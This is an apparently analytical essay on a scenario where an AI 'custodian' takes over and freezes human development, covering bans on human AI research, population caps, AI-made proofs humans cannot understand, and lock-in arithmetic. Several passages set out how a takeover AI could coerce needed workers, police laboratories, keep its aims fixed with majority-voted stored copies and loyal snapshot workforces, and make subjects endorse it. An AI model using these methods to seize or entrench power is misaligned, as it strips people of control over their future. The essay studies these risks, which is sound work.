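This weakens the argument from low resource use. A motive just strong enough to keep people alive might be too weak to keep them free, even though freedom would take almost no extra matter or energy. The assumptions deliberately favour the ban, though. Christiano's figures are upper limits, and a custodian could add guards to reduce *p* further. A ban also creates risks, since it gives people a reason to rebel and may push research into hiding. If *q* is as large as *p*, a ban has no security benefit.

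A ban is most likely to be a better choice than supervision when the custodian is only slightly more capable than people, because its guards might not understand the research they were watching. The case for a ban is also stronger when a single mistake would be irreversible, such as releasing a machine that copies itself faster than anyone can destroy it. If several AIs share power and distrust each other, they might also prefer a ban, because each may fear that another will use human researchers to gain an advantage, and closed laboratories are easier for all of them to verify than supervised ones. A custodian with very limited abilities, as Tegmark's Gatekeeper might be, could also need simple rules such as a ban.

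### The pressure is greatest early

Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AIs that take over are less powerful, and Christiano agrees that a weak AI might struggle to stop humans from being a threat without killing them. The same reasoning applies to a freeze, because human laboratories are most dangerous to an AI when it has only just taken power and is least able to supervise them.

But a new custodian may also need the people it fears. AI Impacts, a research group, suggests that an AI lacking some human skills could try to force or persuade the people who have them to work for it until it acquired the skills itself. It would need all the relevant people to cooperate, which is harder than winning over a small, selected group. The people it needed would include chip makers and electrical engineers. Greenblatt adds that sparing people might help the AI keep human allies during the transition.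 An early custodian might therefore ban independent AI research at once but leave the chip factories open under guard until robots could replace the staff.

This dangerous period could be short. MIRI pictures a superintelligence as at least equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as humans, which gives them about 200 years of thinking each week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but their lead over unaided humans should still grow quickly.

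Nesov describes one way the period could last much longer. The first AIs to match humans might be afraid to build a superintelligence because they wouldn't know how to make it share their interests. If they gained enough influence, they could enforce a pause on more capable AI, perhaps for decades. During the pause they would be stronger than humanity, but not overwhelmingly so. One careless human laboratory could ruin their plan, which would give them strong reason to police AI research and chip making. A commenter on Nesov's essay thinks this unlikely and expects any real human-level AI to favour faster progress.

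As the custodian's lead grows, its security reasons for a ban weaken, but people also lose whatever power they had to demand an end to it. Security therefore explains why a freeze would start much better than why it would be permanent. A custodian that cares even slightly about human development should lift the ban once the danger has passed. A permanent freeze would need a custodian that either wants to preserve people as they are or is indifferent to their development and so has no particular reason to lift the ban.

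### How soon a fixed share stops population growth

Even a custodian that banned nothing would stop population growth if it gave people a fixed share of resources. Suppose the share could support a billion times today's population, and the population grows by 1% a year. The number of years until it is full is

ln(1,000,000,000) ÷ ln(1.01) ≈ 2,080.

A more generous custodian would delay the limit only a little. Doubling humanity's share would add about 70 years, and multiplying it by a thousand would add about 700. The sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity now uses. If people could capture all of it and each used as much as the average person does today, they would reach the limit after about 3,080 years.

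Slower growth makes more difference than a larger share. At 0.1% a year, a billionfold increase takes about 20,700 years. World population now grows by a little less than 1% a year and the rate is falling, so people who reproduce biologically might never reach the limit. If uploads doubled their numbers every year, they would increase a billionfold in 30 years, which gives a custodian worried about resources a reason to restrict copying.

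A human population without a custodian couldn't grow at 1% forever either. Light takes around 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and within several thousand years a population growing at that rate would need new stars faster than anyone could reach them. The custodian's limit would therefore end 1% growth at most a few thousand years earlier. But it would greatly reduce the number of people who could eventually live, because free humans could keep spreading more slowly for billions of years.

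People under a fixed share would also have to choose between more minds and larger ones. Nesov points out that the limit would prevent any of them from growing to match the strongest AIs, however long they live.

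## If the AI does the science, does human knowledge still grow?

An AI custodian that closed human laboratories could keep running its own. It might cure diseases and settle old questions in physics while no human did any research. Whether human knowledge still grew would then depend on what the custodian shared and how much of it people could understand.

| What happens | Do people learn new facts? | Do people understand more? | Is human knowledge frozen? |
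|---|---|---|---|
| People make discoveries themselves | Yes | Yes | No |
| The AI makes the discoveries and people come to understand them | Yes | Yes | No, but human discovery has stopped |
| People use the AI's results without understanding them | Some | No | In part |
| People do no research and the AI tells them nothing | No | No | Yes |

An AI that keeps its findings secret but lets people do research belongs in the top row, however far they lag behind it. A complete freeze requires a ban on human research as well as secrecy. A custodian could also treat each field differently. If it feared rivals, it might teach astronomy freely, hand over medicines without explaining them, and say nothing about computing.

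The question is hardest when people use discoveries they don't understand. They would have better machines and longer lives, and would know some new facts, such as that a certain pill cures malaria. It is less clear that their knowledge would grow in any sense worth caring about.

### Knowing that and understanding why

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of a house that burns down because of faulty wiring. A child who hears this from a parent knows why the house burned down, but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), ties understanding to abilities such as explaining the cause in one's own words and working out what would happen in a similar case. The child lacks these abilities, so couldn't tell whether the house next door was at risk.

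Most of what anyone knows comes from other people's testimony. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. But each part of that experiment had someone who understood it. Under custody, the chain of testimony could end with the AI, and then no human would understand the result. Human understanding would then seem to have stopped growing, even if people kept learning new facts.

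Mathematics shows the difference clearly because a proof is supposed to make testimony unnecessary. In principle, anyone can check a proof for themselves without trusting its author, as De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. Their earlier essay, *After Math* (2026), separates a logical notion of proof from an intelligible one. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, while an intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. The two used to come together because no mathematician could produce an enormously complicated proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it, but AI can now produce a logical proof that isn't intelligible.

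De Toffoli and Duede conclude that an answer without an intelligible proof does not really solve a problem. That goes too far, since people learn something new from the answer alone. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that people still lack a proof they can understand.

### The proofs of 2026

Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture concerns puzzles made of many constraints, each linking two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. According to the conjecture, for any two small numbers ε and δ, if the variables have enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the constraints from puzzles where none satisfies more than a fraction δ. (A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.) If the conjecture is true, then for many practical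 optimization problems it is NP-hard to find even slightly better approximations than the standard ones.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of a conjecture that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had long been working to prove. Lean, a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof, had certified it. The next day, her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the proofs were yet understood by any human. Moshkovitz texted him that the paper was impossible to read without AI help and cited earlier work without explaining how it got round known impossibility results. The proof depended on a strange recursive code, unlike the ones researchers normally use, which she called "some alien craziness". She still suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist.

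Human researchers were still working on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who hurried to publish their own milestone result when rumours of the AI proof spread.

The gap was larger for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with the company's AI model Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Alpöge published no readable version, which would have run to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*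 (Landymore, 2026). The Association for Human Mathematics objected that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof. Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Even a readable paper may not explain the proof that the computer checked. Leo Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof released with it. A reader could understand the written proof and still not know how the verified one works.

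Authors can now lack this understanding too. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because AI makes it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems "without the need for the authors to understand the problem". Its committee feared talks by people who couldn't answer basic questions about their own papers, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. Each author may now appear on at most five submissions, and every paper needs a video in which an author explains it. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

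The STOC committee guessed that it would receive 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. Its public list has 1,665, despite the limit. This shows that the number of papers is growing quickly, but nobody has counted how many authors do not understand their own work.

### Does understanding catch up?

In several cases people have built on an AI's result. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 "unit distance" conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the model's result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine.

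In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a whole network, and researchers had sought a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding one for decades. Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the main ideas came entirely from AI. The three authors verified, simplified and clarified them.

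Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster spent weeks reworking AI-assisted arguments about fluid equations into an acceptable form. Buckmaster then explained some of the key ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao by phone, which Tao (2026) called a refreshing change from communicating through AI. When several more proofs appeared on November 20, Tao listed them by how "digested" they were, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People could read the Euler proof. The Navier–Stokes proof had a clear strategy but still needed a proper write-up, and the Riemann proof existed only in Lean.

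Human understanding is still growing, but it is falling behind discovery, at least for the largest proofs. Results are arriving so quickly that Aaronson says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he couldn't possibly write a post about every major one.

The gap between what AI discovers and what people understand could widen enormously while human knowledge kept growing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. If spending stayed the same and every discovery took the same amount of computing, AI would make about a million times as many discoveries a year after a decade. Suppose that people, with AI help, doubled the number of discoveries they could understand each year. After a decade they would understand about a thousand times as many a year, but the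 share of new discoveries they understood would have fallen to a thousandth of what it was. The doubling is an illustrative assumption, but human understanding would grow even if people took in the same number of discoveries every year.

Human knowledge would stop growing if people gave up trying, or if each new result depended on so many undigested ones that nobody could learn enough in a lifetime to understand it. Tao (2026) saw how people might begin to give up. The Navier–Stokes problem had little direct use in weather forecasting, and much of its value lay in the further advances that work on it could produce. Days before OpenAI announced its solution, Tao warned that a primarily AI-generated answer could spoil the problem as a source of those advances.

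The record of 2026 is weak evidence of what would happen under custody. OpenAI and Anthropic published their proofs and wanted people to admire them, while a custodian might publish nothing. The mathematicians now working through these proofs learned their subject before machines could do it for them, and some had spent decades on the same problems. People two generations later might not have the training to start understanding such proofs.

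Mathematics is also unusually easy to share, because a person with a computer can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. Checking a claim about a new particle, however, might require an accelerator that the custodian has closed.

### AI teachers

An AI that can make discoveries can presumably explain them too, and it could give every person a tireless private tutor. Until now, someone who wanted to understand a new proof has needed access to one of the few people who already understood it. AI tutors could end this shortage of teachers, and more people might understand more science than ever before, even if no human discovered anything again.

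Moshkovitz's experience offers some support. When she couldn't find clear statements of what one part of the Unique Games proof established, she asked OpenAI's model Astra, which assembled them from claims scattered through the paper. She imagined "a math world that's heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas", where AI would check those ideas and carry them out. She also thought people had a lot to learn from "the aliens".

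In a 2025 experiment by Gregory Kestin and colleagues, Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class. But in a study of Turkish high-school students published the same year, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that an ordinary chatbot improved students' practice scores, but they did worse than their classmates once they lost access to it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. Both experiments used models that are now old and material that teachers already understood, so they don't show whether an AI could teach a 60,000-page proof.

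Some truths may have no explanation short enough for a human mind. But an AI is well placed to find a shorter explanation where one exists, and it may be able to shorten the Riemann proof a great deal. The argument for AI teachers seems right about what is possible, since a custodian that wanted people to understand its discoveries could probably keep human knowledge growing for a long time.

However, the custodian would have to want to teach people what it discovers, and one that feared rivals would have a reason to leave gaps in the lessons. Spreading existing knowledge to more people also counts as growth, but that growth would end once everyone had learned what they could if the custodian never taught anything new.

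### Is being told worse than finding out?

Even with perfect teaching, people would still be studying discoveries made by other minds. Bernard Suits imagined a similar situation in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical book about games. It describes a utopia where machines supply every need and have already answered every scientific question. One inhabitant still wants to do research, so he refuses to look up the answers, much as someone doing a crossword avoids the solution. Suits concluded that the inhabitant's research had become a game.

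Thomas Hurka argues in *Games and the Good* (2006) that games can be valuable because achieving something difficult is good in itself, even when the goal is trivial. Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently produces a result. She measures difficulty by effort and attributes much of an achievement's value to the person's use of will and reason.

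On either account, simply receiving an answer is not an achievement. But working through a very hard proof can be, and so can rediscovering a result an AI already has, because neither account requires being first. Custody would end this kind of value only if the custodian made all intellectual work easy or stopped people from attempting it.

Rediscovery still lacks some of the value of discovery, because a researcher who rediscovers a treatment doesn't help patients who would otherwise have gone without it. De Toffoli and Duede also resist the idea that mathematicians should just keep playing, as chess players did after computers beat them, because mathematicians also invent concepts, choose which questions to ask and sustain a community. People under custody could go on doing much of this if they were free to, and it would be more than a game.

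Some researchers feel a real loss when AI does the science. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) is a researcher's account of his "complicated mix of feelings" about AI reaching a problem he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student, one that had led to some of his proudest work. He also wrote that he cared deeply about the answers to other problems in the same batch. Most people never make a scientific discovery, though, and would lose more if they could no longer understand new ones.

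Achievement is also a poor reason to withhold results that people need. Asking an AI to hide a cancer treatment so that human researchers could have the satisfaction of finding it would do far more harm than good. But hiding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would harm hardly anyone, so an AI custodian could leave room for human achievement by withholding such answers until someone asked for them.

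## How long could such a freeze last?

A freeze that ended after a hundred years would be hard on the people who lived through it, but humanity could then carry on from where it had stopped. Only a lasting freeze can be an existential catastrophe, and in 2013 Bostrom gave a reason to doubt that a freeze would last. The longer the period, the less likely a civilization is to spend all of it between collapse and technological maturity. A civilization could easily stay there for a decade, but to stay for ten million years it would have to avoid every disaster large enough to destroy it and also fail, in every generation, to make the discoveries that would bring it to maturity.

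That argument applies to civilizations that nobody is holding in place. A capable custodian could keep a human civilization from collapsing by deflecting asteroids and stopping wars, and from advancing by closing the laboratories. If the custodian had reached maturity, it would have left the unstable middle itself. The freeze could then last as long as the custodian did, provided its goals didn't change.

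### How an AI could keep its aims

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, concludes that institutions run by AI could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The philosopher William MacAskill restates their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), using the example of a world power that wants to enforce its constitution forever. A custodian could enforce a freeze by the same method.

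The custodian would first preserve its aims by digitally storing a complete AI that understands and shares them. The meaning of a written law depends on how later readers interpret it, but a stored AI can answer questions about cases nobody foresaw. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them about the US Constitution.

The custodian would keep copies in different places and compare them. Suppose it has 11 copies, each with an independent 1% chance of damage in any year, and once a year it restores any copy that differs from the majority. The majority can be wrong only if at least six copies are damaged in the same year, which has a probability of about 4 in 10 billion. With 21 copies, the probability falls below one in a quadrillion. These figures assume that damage to each copy is independent, but a design flaw or a computer virus could affect every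 copy at once.

The AIs that handle daily enforcement may need to learn, and learning changes them. The custodian can reload the original from time to time and have it check that they still share its aims. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a cruder option, taking a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and repeatedly replacing the workforce with fresh copies. A custodian with this kind of workforce would not depend, as human dictators do, on soldiers and officials who may change sides.

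The last condition is that no outsider is strong enough to interfere. A single custodian with no rivals meets it automatically. Several custodians might meet it by treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that advanced AI could bind two automated armies to an agreement indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it. A freeze that several AIs adopted because they distrusted one another could therefore continue after all of them had stopped wanting it.

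No regime has ever stopped the world from changing, which seems to count against a lasting freeze. MacAskill replies in the Forethought essay that past change doesn't rule out a later freeze, just as a roulette ball moves wildly before it settles. Rulers have lost control of the future because they died, their successors had different values, and new inventions and foreign rivals upset their plans. An AI could avoid death by copying itself, design successors that share its values, and eventually run out of things to invent.

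### Would its aims really stay fixed?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality brings stable values. In the Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, but their values often change greatly. Software can be copied forever, but it "consistently rots". He thinks a permanent takeover is remotely possible only if a single AI improves itself very quickly and overpowers everyone else, and he is sceptical of that scenario.

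Firms and nations are a weak comparison because they replace their members with different people, whereas an AI can replace a guard with an exact copy. Old software is a better comparison. It stops working largely because the machines and other programs around it change, but a custodian that has frozen human development has made its humans unusually predictable. A saved copy of the AI that could supervise medieval farmers in the first year could probably still do so in the millionth.

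The custodian's other activities are less predictable. If it spreads through the galaxy or continues doing science, it will need to learn, and learning may lead it to reinterpret its goals. Having the original custodian check its successors helps only if it can understand them. A custodian that wanted to build something much smarter than itself would face the same alignment problem that its human developers failed to solve.

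Nobody has run an AI for even a few decades to see whether its aims hold, so a claim about millions of years is a very long extrapolation. Holden Karnofsky argued that this century could be the most important in history, partly because AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he named this lock-in as a weak point in his case, called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it.

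Even perfectly stable aims don't guarantee a permanent freeze. If the custodian imposed the freeze only for its own security and otherwise wanted people to flourish, then the better it preserved these aims, the more reliably it would lift the freeze once the danger had passed.

### The arithmetic of survival

If the freeze has the same chance *p* of ending each year, the chance that it survives for *T* years is

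(1 − *p*)^*T*.

| Yearly chance of ending | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 0.005% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |

A custodian that seems very secure from one century to the next may still have almost no chance of lasting ten thousand years. For a million-year freeze to be more likely than not, *p*, the yearly chance that the freeze ends, must be below about 0.7 in a million. A million years is about how long a typical mammal species lasts. The oldest human institutions have lasted two or three thousand years.

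The formula assumes that the danger never changes. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) gives evidence that this holds for even-toed hoofed mammals, such as deer and pigs, because old species were as likely to die out as young ones. The paper describes a power law as the alternative. Under a power law, something that has lasted *t* years survives the next one with probability (*t* / (*t* + 1))^*k*, where *k* is a constant. This probability rises toward 1 as *t* grows.

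In the Forethought essay, MacAskill gives a reason to expect a freeze to become more secure with age, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to make itself secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on. He gives no failure rates, but if each period carried a 5% risk of failure, the chance of getting through the first 17, which cover about 1.3 million years, would be 0.95^17, or about 42%. If the risk also halved with every period, the freeze would have about a 90% chance of never ending, whereas a constant yearly risk of any size would eventually end it.

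The danger to a custodian would plausibly be highest at the start, when people could still hurt it, and might rise again much later if it met something equally powerful. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021), which concerns how long signs of alien technology might last, includes a model that is less plausible for a custodian, in which the yearly risk climbs for the first 1,000 years, stays level until year 10,000 and then declines.

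Not knowing *p* makes a very long freeze more likely than a single best guess would imply. Suppose there is a 90% chance that custodians are fragile, with *p* at 1 in 100 a year, and a 10% chance that they are robust, with *p* at 1 in 10 million a year. The chance of a million-year freeze is then about 9%, nearly all of it from the robust case. Using the average *p*, about 0.9% a year, would put that chance close to zero. If the freeze were still in place after 1,000 years, the probability that the custodians were robust would have risen from 10% to more than 99.9%.

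### Recovery or extinction

A freeze that is likely to break isn't necessarily good news, because it may break the wrong way. If each year brings a chance *r* that the freeze ends in recovery and a chance *x* that it ends in extinction, the chance of eventual recovery is

*r* / (*r* + *x*).

If *r* is 1 in 10,000 per year and *x* is 3 in 10,000, the freeze lasts about 2,500 years on average and has a 25% chance of ending in recovery. A longer freeze could be preferable if it were more likely to end in recovery.

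If the custodian's aims drift, the freeze is probably more likely to end in extinction than in renewed development. If people survive only because of the small motive that Greenblatt describes, a random change is more likely to erase it than to make it more generous. An AI that lost interest in the freeze might let people develop again. If it lost interest in the people as well, it could destroy them as a by-product of its other projects.

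Competition among AIs could have the same result without any single AI changing its mind. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AIs that can either use some of their resources to help humans or use them all to copy themselves. Related AIs share software and hardware, so they tend to fail together, and humans then choose which to restore. If humans favour the helpful ones, natural selection can favour some helpfulness even though it slows an AI's growth in normal times. This advantage is lost once AIs can restore themselves. Helpfulness can then disappear and, under some conditions in the model, the human population falls to zero.

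Lo and Zhao assume that AIs acting only for themselves harm people, so their model can't be used to show that they would. But it does identify a danger to people whose custodians copy themselves and compete, which is selection among those custodians. The model also suggests that people would have some protection in the early years, while AIs still depend on humans for restoration. These AIs decline along with humans, which in the model prevents them from driving humanity to extinction. A custodian that allowed only exact copies of itself would face much less selection, since the copies would differ very little.

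Open war between custodians could kill people as bystanders. It could also free them, if one side wanted human allies or if both sides were too badly damaged to keep enforcing the freeze. Survival would depend largely on how people lived. Farmers could outlive a broken custodian, but people in a sealed shelter might not, and uploads would stop running when their computers failed.

A planned release is the surest route to recovery. MacAskill notes in the Forethought essay that even a world dictator might later choose to cede power. An AI might do so because it had set a date in advance or because the threat it was guarding against had passed. The AI in Tegmark's reversion scenario releases people by destroying itself. After a release, humanity could resume its development, but it would have only a small share of the universe if the custodian had claimed other galaxies in the meantime and didn't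 give them back.

Contact with other civilizations would probably come too late to affect a freeze unless it lasted hundreds of millions of years. Hanson expects a power that dominated Earth's civilization to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, so he argues on Overcoming Bias that its dominance would not last "forever". Contact could lead to anything from rescue to extinction. An expanding custodian would probably meet the aliens far from Earth, so the humans in its custody might never know.

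If people resisted successfully, they would recover, provided they could run the systems that had kept them alive. Success is most plausible in the first years, when the custodian is weakest. Later, people might no longer want to resist. MacAskill suggests in the Forethought essay that future rulers could design their subjects to endorse them, which would make even surveillance unnecessary. A failed uprising could be worse than none, since it might convince a wavering custodian that people were too dangerous to keep.

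### When would a freeze count as permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts human disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over civilization's direction and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. A freeze that eventually ends does not qualify, however long it lasts. Showing that people have not recovered by a particular date is not enough either, because one must also explain why every realistic route to recovery would stay closed.

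This is a useful check on claims about lock-in, but it depends heavily on what counts as "realistic". If people had a one-in-a-billion chance each year of overthrowing their custodian, they would still have a route back, but not one they could rely on. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat a stable totalitarian regime as a grave risk even if a revolution remains possible but very unlikely, because humanity would keep its potential while losing most of the value it could expect. Their approach seems better for deciding what to prevent, since it doesn't require showing that every escape is impossible.

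The test would also need changing to apply to frozen development, since a custodian might allow research again while keeping all its power. It would have to count every route by which human development could resume, including a decision by the custodian that people could do nothing to bring about. Under this test, a freeze would be temporary if the custodian had firmly committed to ending it in a million years, even though that is some 40,000 generations away.

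## How much value would be lost, and how can it be estimated?

A comfortable freeze lasting a million years would contain an enormous number of good lives. To estimate the value lost, we have to compare those lives with the ones people would have had if they had kept developing. A simple way is to multiply the number of people alive each year by how well they live, add up the results over all the years, and compare the totals for the two futures.

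Toby Ord graphs this sum in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. The horizontal axis is time, the vertical axis is the value of humanity at each moment, and the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. The area between the curves with and without an event measures how much that event matters. Ord gives later years the same weight as earlier ones. The method suits many theories of what makes life good, provided that value can be added up and each period counts separately, so it leaves out any value that depends on the order in which better and worse periods come.

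Ord describes four simple ways to raise the total. In the table, *n* is the value of a year now, *a* is the average over the whole future, *e* is the value of a year at the end, and *T* is the number of years humanity has left. The first two formulas are approximations for small changes, and all four treat the date of humanity's end as fixed.

| Change | Effect on the curve | Value added |
|---|---|---|
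| Advancement | Every later stage arrives *y* years sooner | (*e* − *n*) × *y* |
| Speed-up | Progress runs *s* times as fast from now on | (*e* − *a*) × (1 − 1/*s*) × *T* |
| Gain | Value rises by a fixed amount *g* at all times | *g* × *T* |
| Enhancement | Value is *k* times as high at all times | (*k* − 1) × *a* × *T* |

The effects of an advancement last forever, but its value does not depend on how long humanity survives, because it only replaces a little time at today's level with a little time at the final level. The other three are worth more the longer the future is.

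Each change has an opposite, and the opposite of an advancement is a delay. Ord models a delay by inserting a flat stretch at the present level, after which the curve continues as before. A temporary freeze has exactly this shape. A permanent freeze is a slow-down so extreme that progress stops and the curve never rises further. This change is far too large for Ord's approximations, so it needs a separate calculation.

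The philosopher Nick Beckstead drew a similar distinction earlier, in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He pictures the world's "development trajectory" as a set of graphs of wealth, technology, happiness, science and culture over time. Some events only speed up progress along the trajectory. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else soon would have. Other events alter the trajectory itself, as the US Constitution did, since its framers could easily have written it differently and it has proved hard to amend. *Past and future trajectory changes*, a post on the EA Forum, gives three conditions for such a change: it must be extremely long lasting, not have been inevitable, and matter morally. A permanent freeze meets the first condition by definition. It would fail the second if human progress was going to stall anyway. Whether it meets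 the third depends on how much better life would have become.

### A million years with and without progress

Suppose ten billion people live on Earth at any time for the next million years. Let the welfare of a person in the freeze be 1, where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Without the freeze, welfare rises steadily from 1 to *W* over the first thousand years and then stays there.

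During the climb, welfare averages (1 + *W*)/2. For each of the ten billion places in the population, the open future therefore contains

1,000 × (1 + *W*)/2 + 999,000 × *W*

units of welfare, and the frozen future contains 1,000,000. If *W* is 1.2, the open future comes to 1,199,900 and the freeze destroys 16.7% of it. If *W* is 10, the open future comes to 9,995,500 and the freeze destroys 90%. The thousand-year climb is such a small part of a million years that the share lost is very nearly

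1 − 1/*W*.

The table shows what happens if the climb takes a hundred times as long.

| Welfare without the freeze (*W*) | Loss if the climb takes 1,000 years | Loss if it takes 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 16.7% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| 10 | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 98.9% |

The value lost depends on the level humanity would have reached, and hardly at all on how fast it would have progressed. This makes the loss hard to estimate, because historians and economists know a fair amount about the pace of progress but almost nothing about its eventual ceiling.

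A temporary freeze is far less serious. If *W* is 10 and the custodian lets people resume their development after a thousand years, they spend those years at level 1 instead of level 10. The net loss is about 0.09% of the value of the open future.

The estimated loss also depends on how well people live during the freeze. A custodian that cured every illness before the freeze might double people's welfare during it from 1 to 2. If free people would still have reached 10, the loss falls from 90% to 80%.

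The estimate also depends on where the zero point for welfare is set. Some philosophers hold that a life adds value only if its welfare exceeds a critical level. If that level is 0.5, welfare of 1 counts as 0.5 and welfare of 1.2 counts as 0.7, so the loss rises from 17% to 29%. If free humanity would have supported twice as many people on Earth, a total utilitarian would put the loss at 58% when *W* is 1.2 and 95% when *W* is 10. Someone who cares about average welfare at each time would ignore the difference in population and put the loss at 17% and 90%.

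### When safety makes up for lost progress

The example assumes that humanity lasts equally long either way, but a freeze might stop people from inventing something that would kill them all. Suppose that humanity lasts *D* times as long on average if it is frozen. The frozen future is then worth *D*/*W* times as much as the open one, so by this measure the freeze is better when *D* is greater than *W*.

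*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) contains a case that fits this rule. In it, terrorists have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. The government would also entrench authoritarian control and make civilization 5% less valuable at all later times. *D* is 1/0.99 (about 1.01) and *W* is 1/0.95 (about 1.05), so the extra safety does not justify the loss in value. Under Bostrom's Maxipok rule, the government would still be the better choice, because only the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe counts.

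How large *D* could be depends mainly on whether the danger to free people would pass. Suppose free people face a single dangerous period with a probability *x* of extinction and, if they survive it, last as long as they would have in the freeze. Then *D* is 1/(1 − *x*). *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* reports two forecasts of the risk of human extinction this century, about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). A 4% risk makes *D* about 1.04, and even a 20% risk makes it only 1.25. If *W* is 10, the freeze is better only if the risk exceeds 90%. In general, the break-even risk is 1 − 1/*W*, which equals the share of value that the freeze destroys.

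The answer is very different if the danger never passes. At a constant 4% risk per century, free people would last about 2,500 years on average. If the freeze kept humanity alive for a million years, *D* would be 400. The threshold would also be a little lower than *W*, because free humanity would often die out before finishing its climb. For a *W* of 10, any *D* above about 8.4 would be enough.

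Bostrom expects the risk to fall once a civilization is technologically mature, because it would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover and superintelligent help in foreseeing trouble. If he is right, assuming a constant risk for thousands of centuries is far too pessimistic. But a single invention might reliably destroy any civilization that made it. Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, argues that progress could be good or bad overall depending on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity, and that too little is known to settle this. If progress does bring the end forward, even a thousand-year freeze is a small benefit, because people get an extra thousand years at their present level and everything that would have happened afterwards still happens, a thousand years later.

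*D* should include only the extra protection that comes from stopping human development, not the safety that custody provides anyway. A custodian that can deflect asteroids and prevent wars can do both while people go on developing. If the custodian is powerful enough to supervise every laboratory, as Vladimir Nesov expects a superintelligence to be, freezing people could add almost no protection. A weaker custodian might keep people much safer by freezing them. If helplessness makes people more likely to die when the custodian's aims drift, *D* could be less than 1.

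The comparison also treats lives as interchangeable across time. When *D* and *W* are both 10, it gives the same score to ten million years of comfortable stagnation and one million years of lives ten times as good. Many people would prefer one to the other. The comparison gives no special weight to people already alive, for whom avoiding extinction this century is likely to matter more than anything that happens a thousand years from now.

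### How much better could life get?

With the population fixed, *W* depends on how good a human life can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* collects mixed evidence about the best experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that the ecstasy of love was so great that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of it. Fyodor Dostoevsky said something similar about the moments of bliss that came with his epilepsy. In a survey that asked people to compare their two most intense experiences, more than half rated the top one at least twice as intense as the next.

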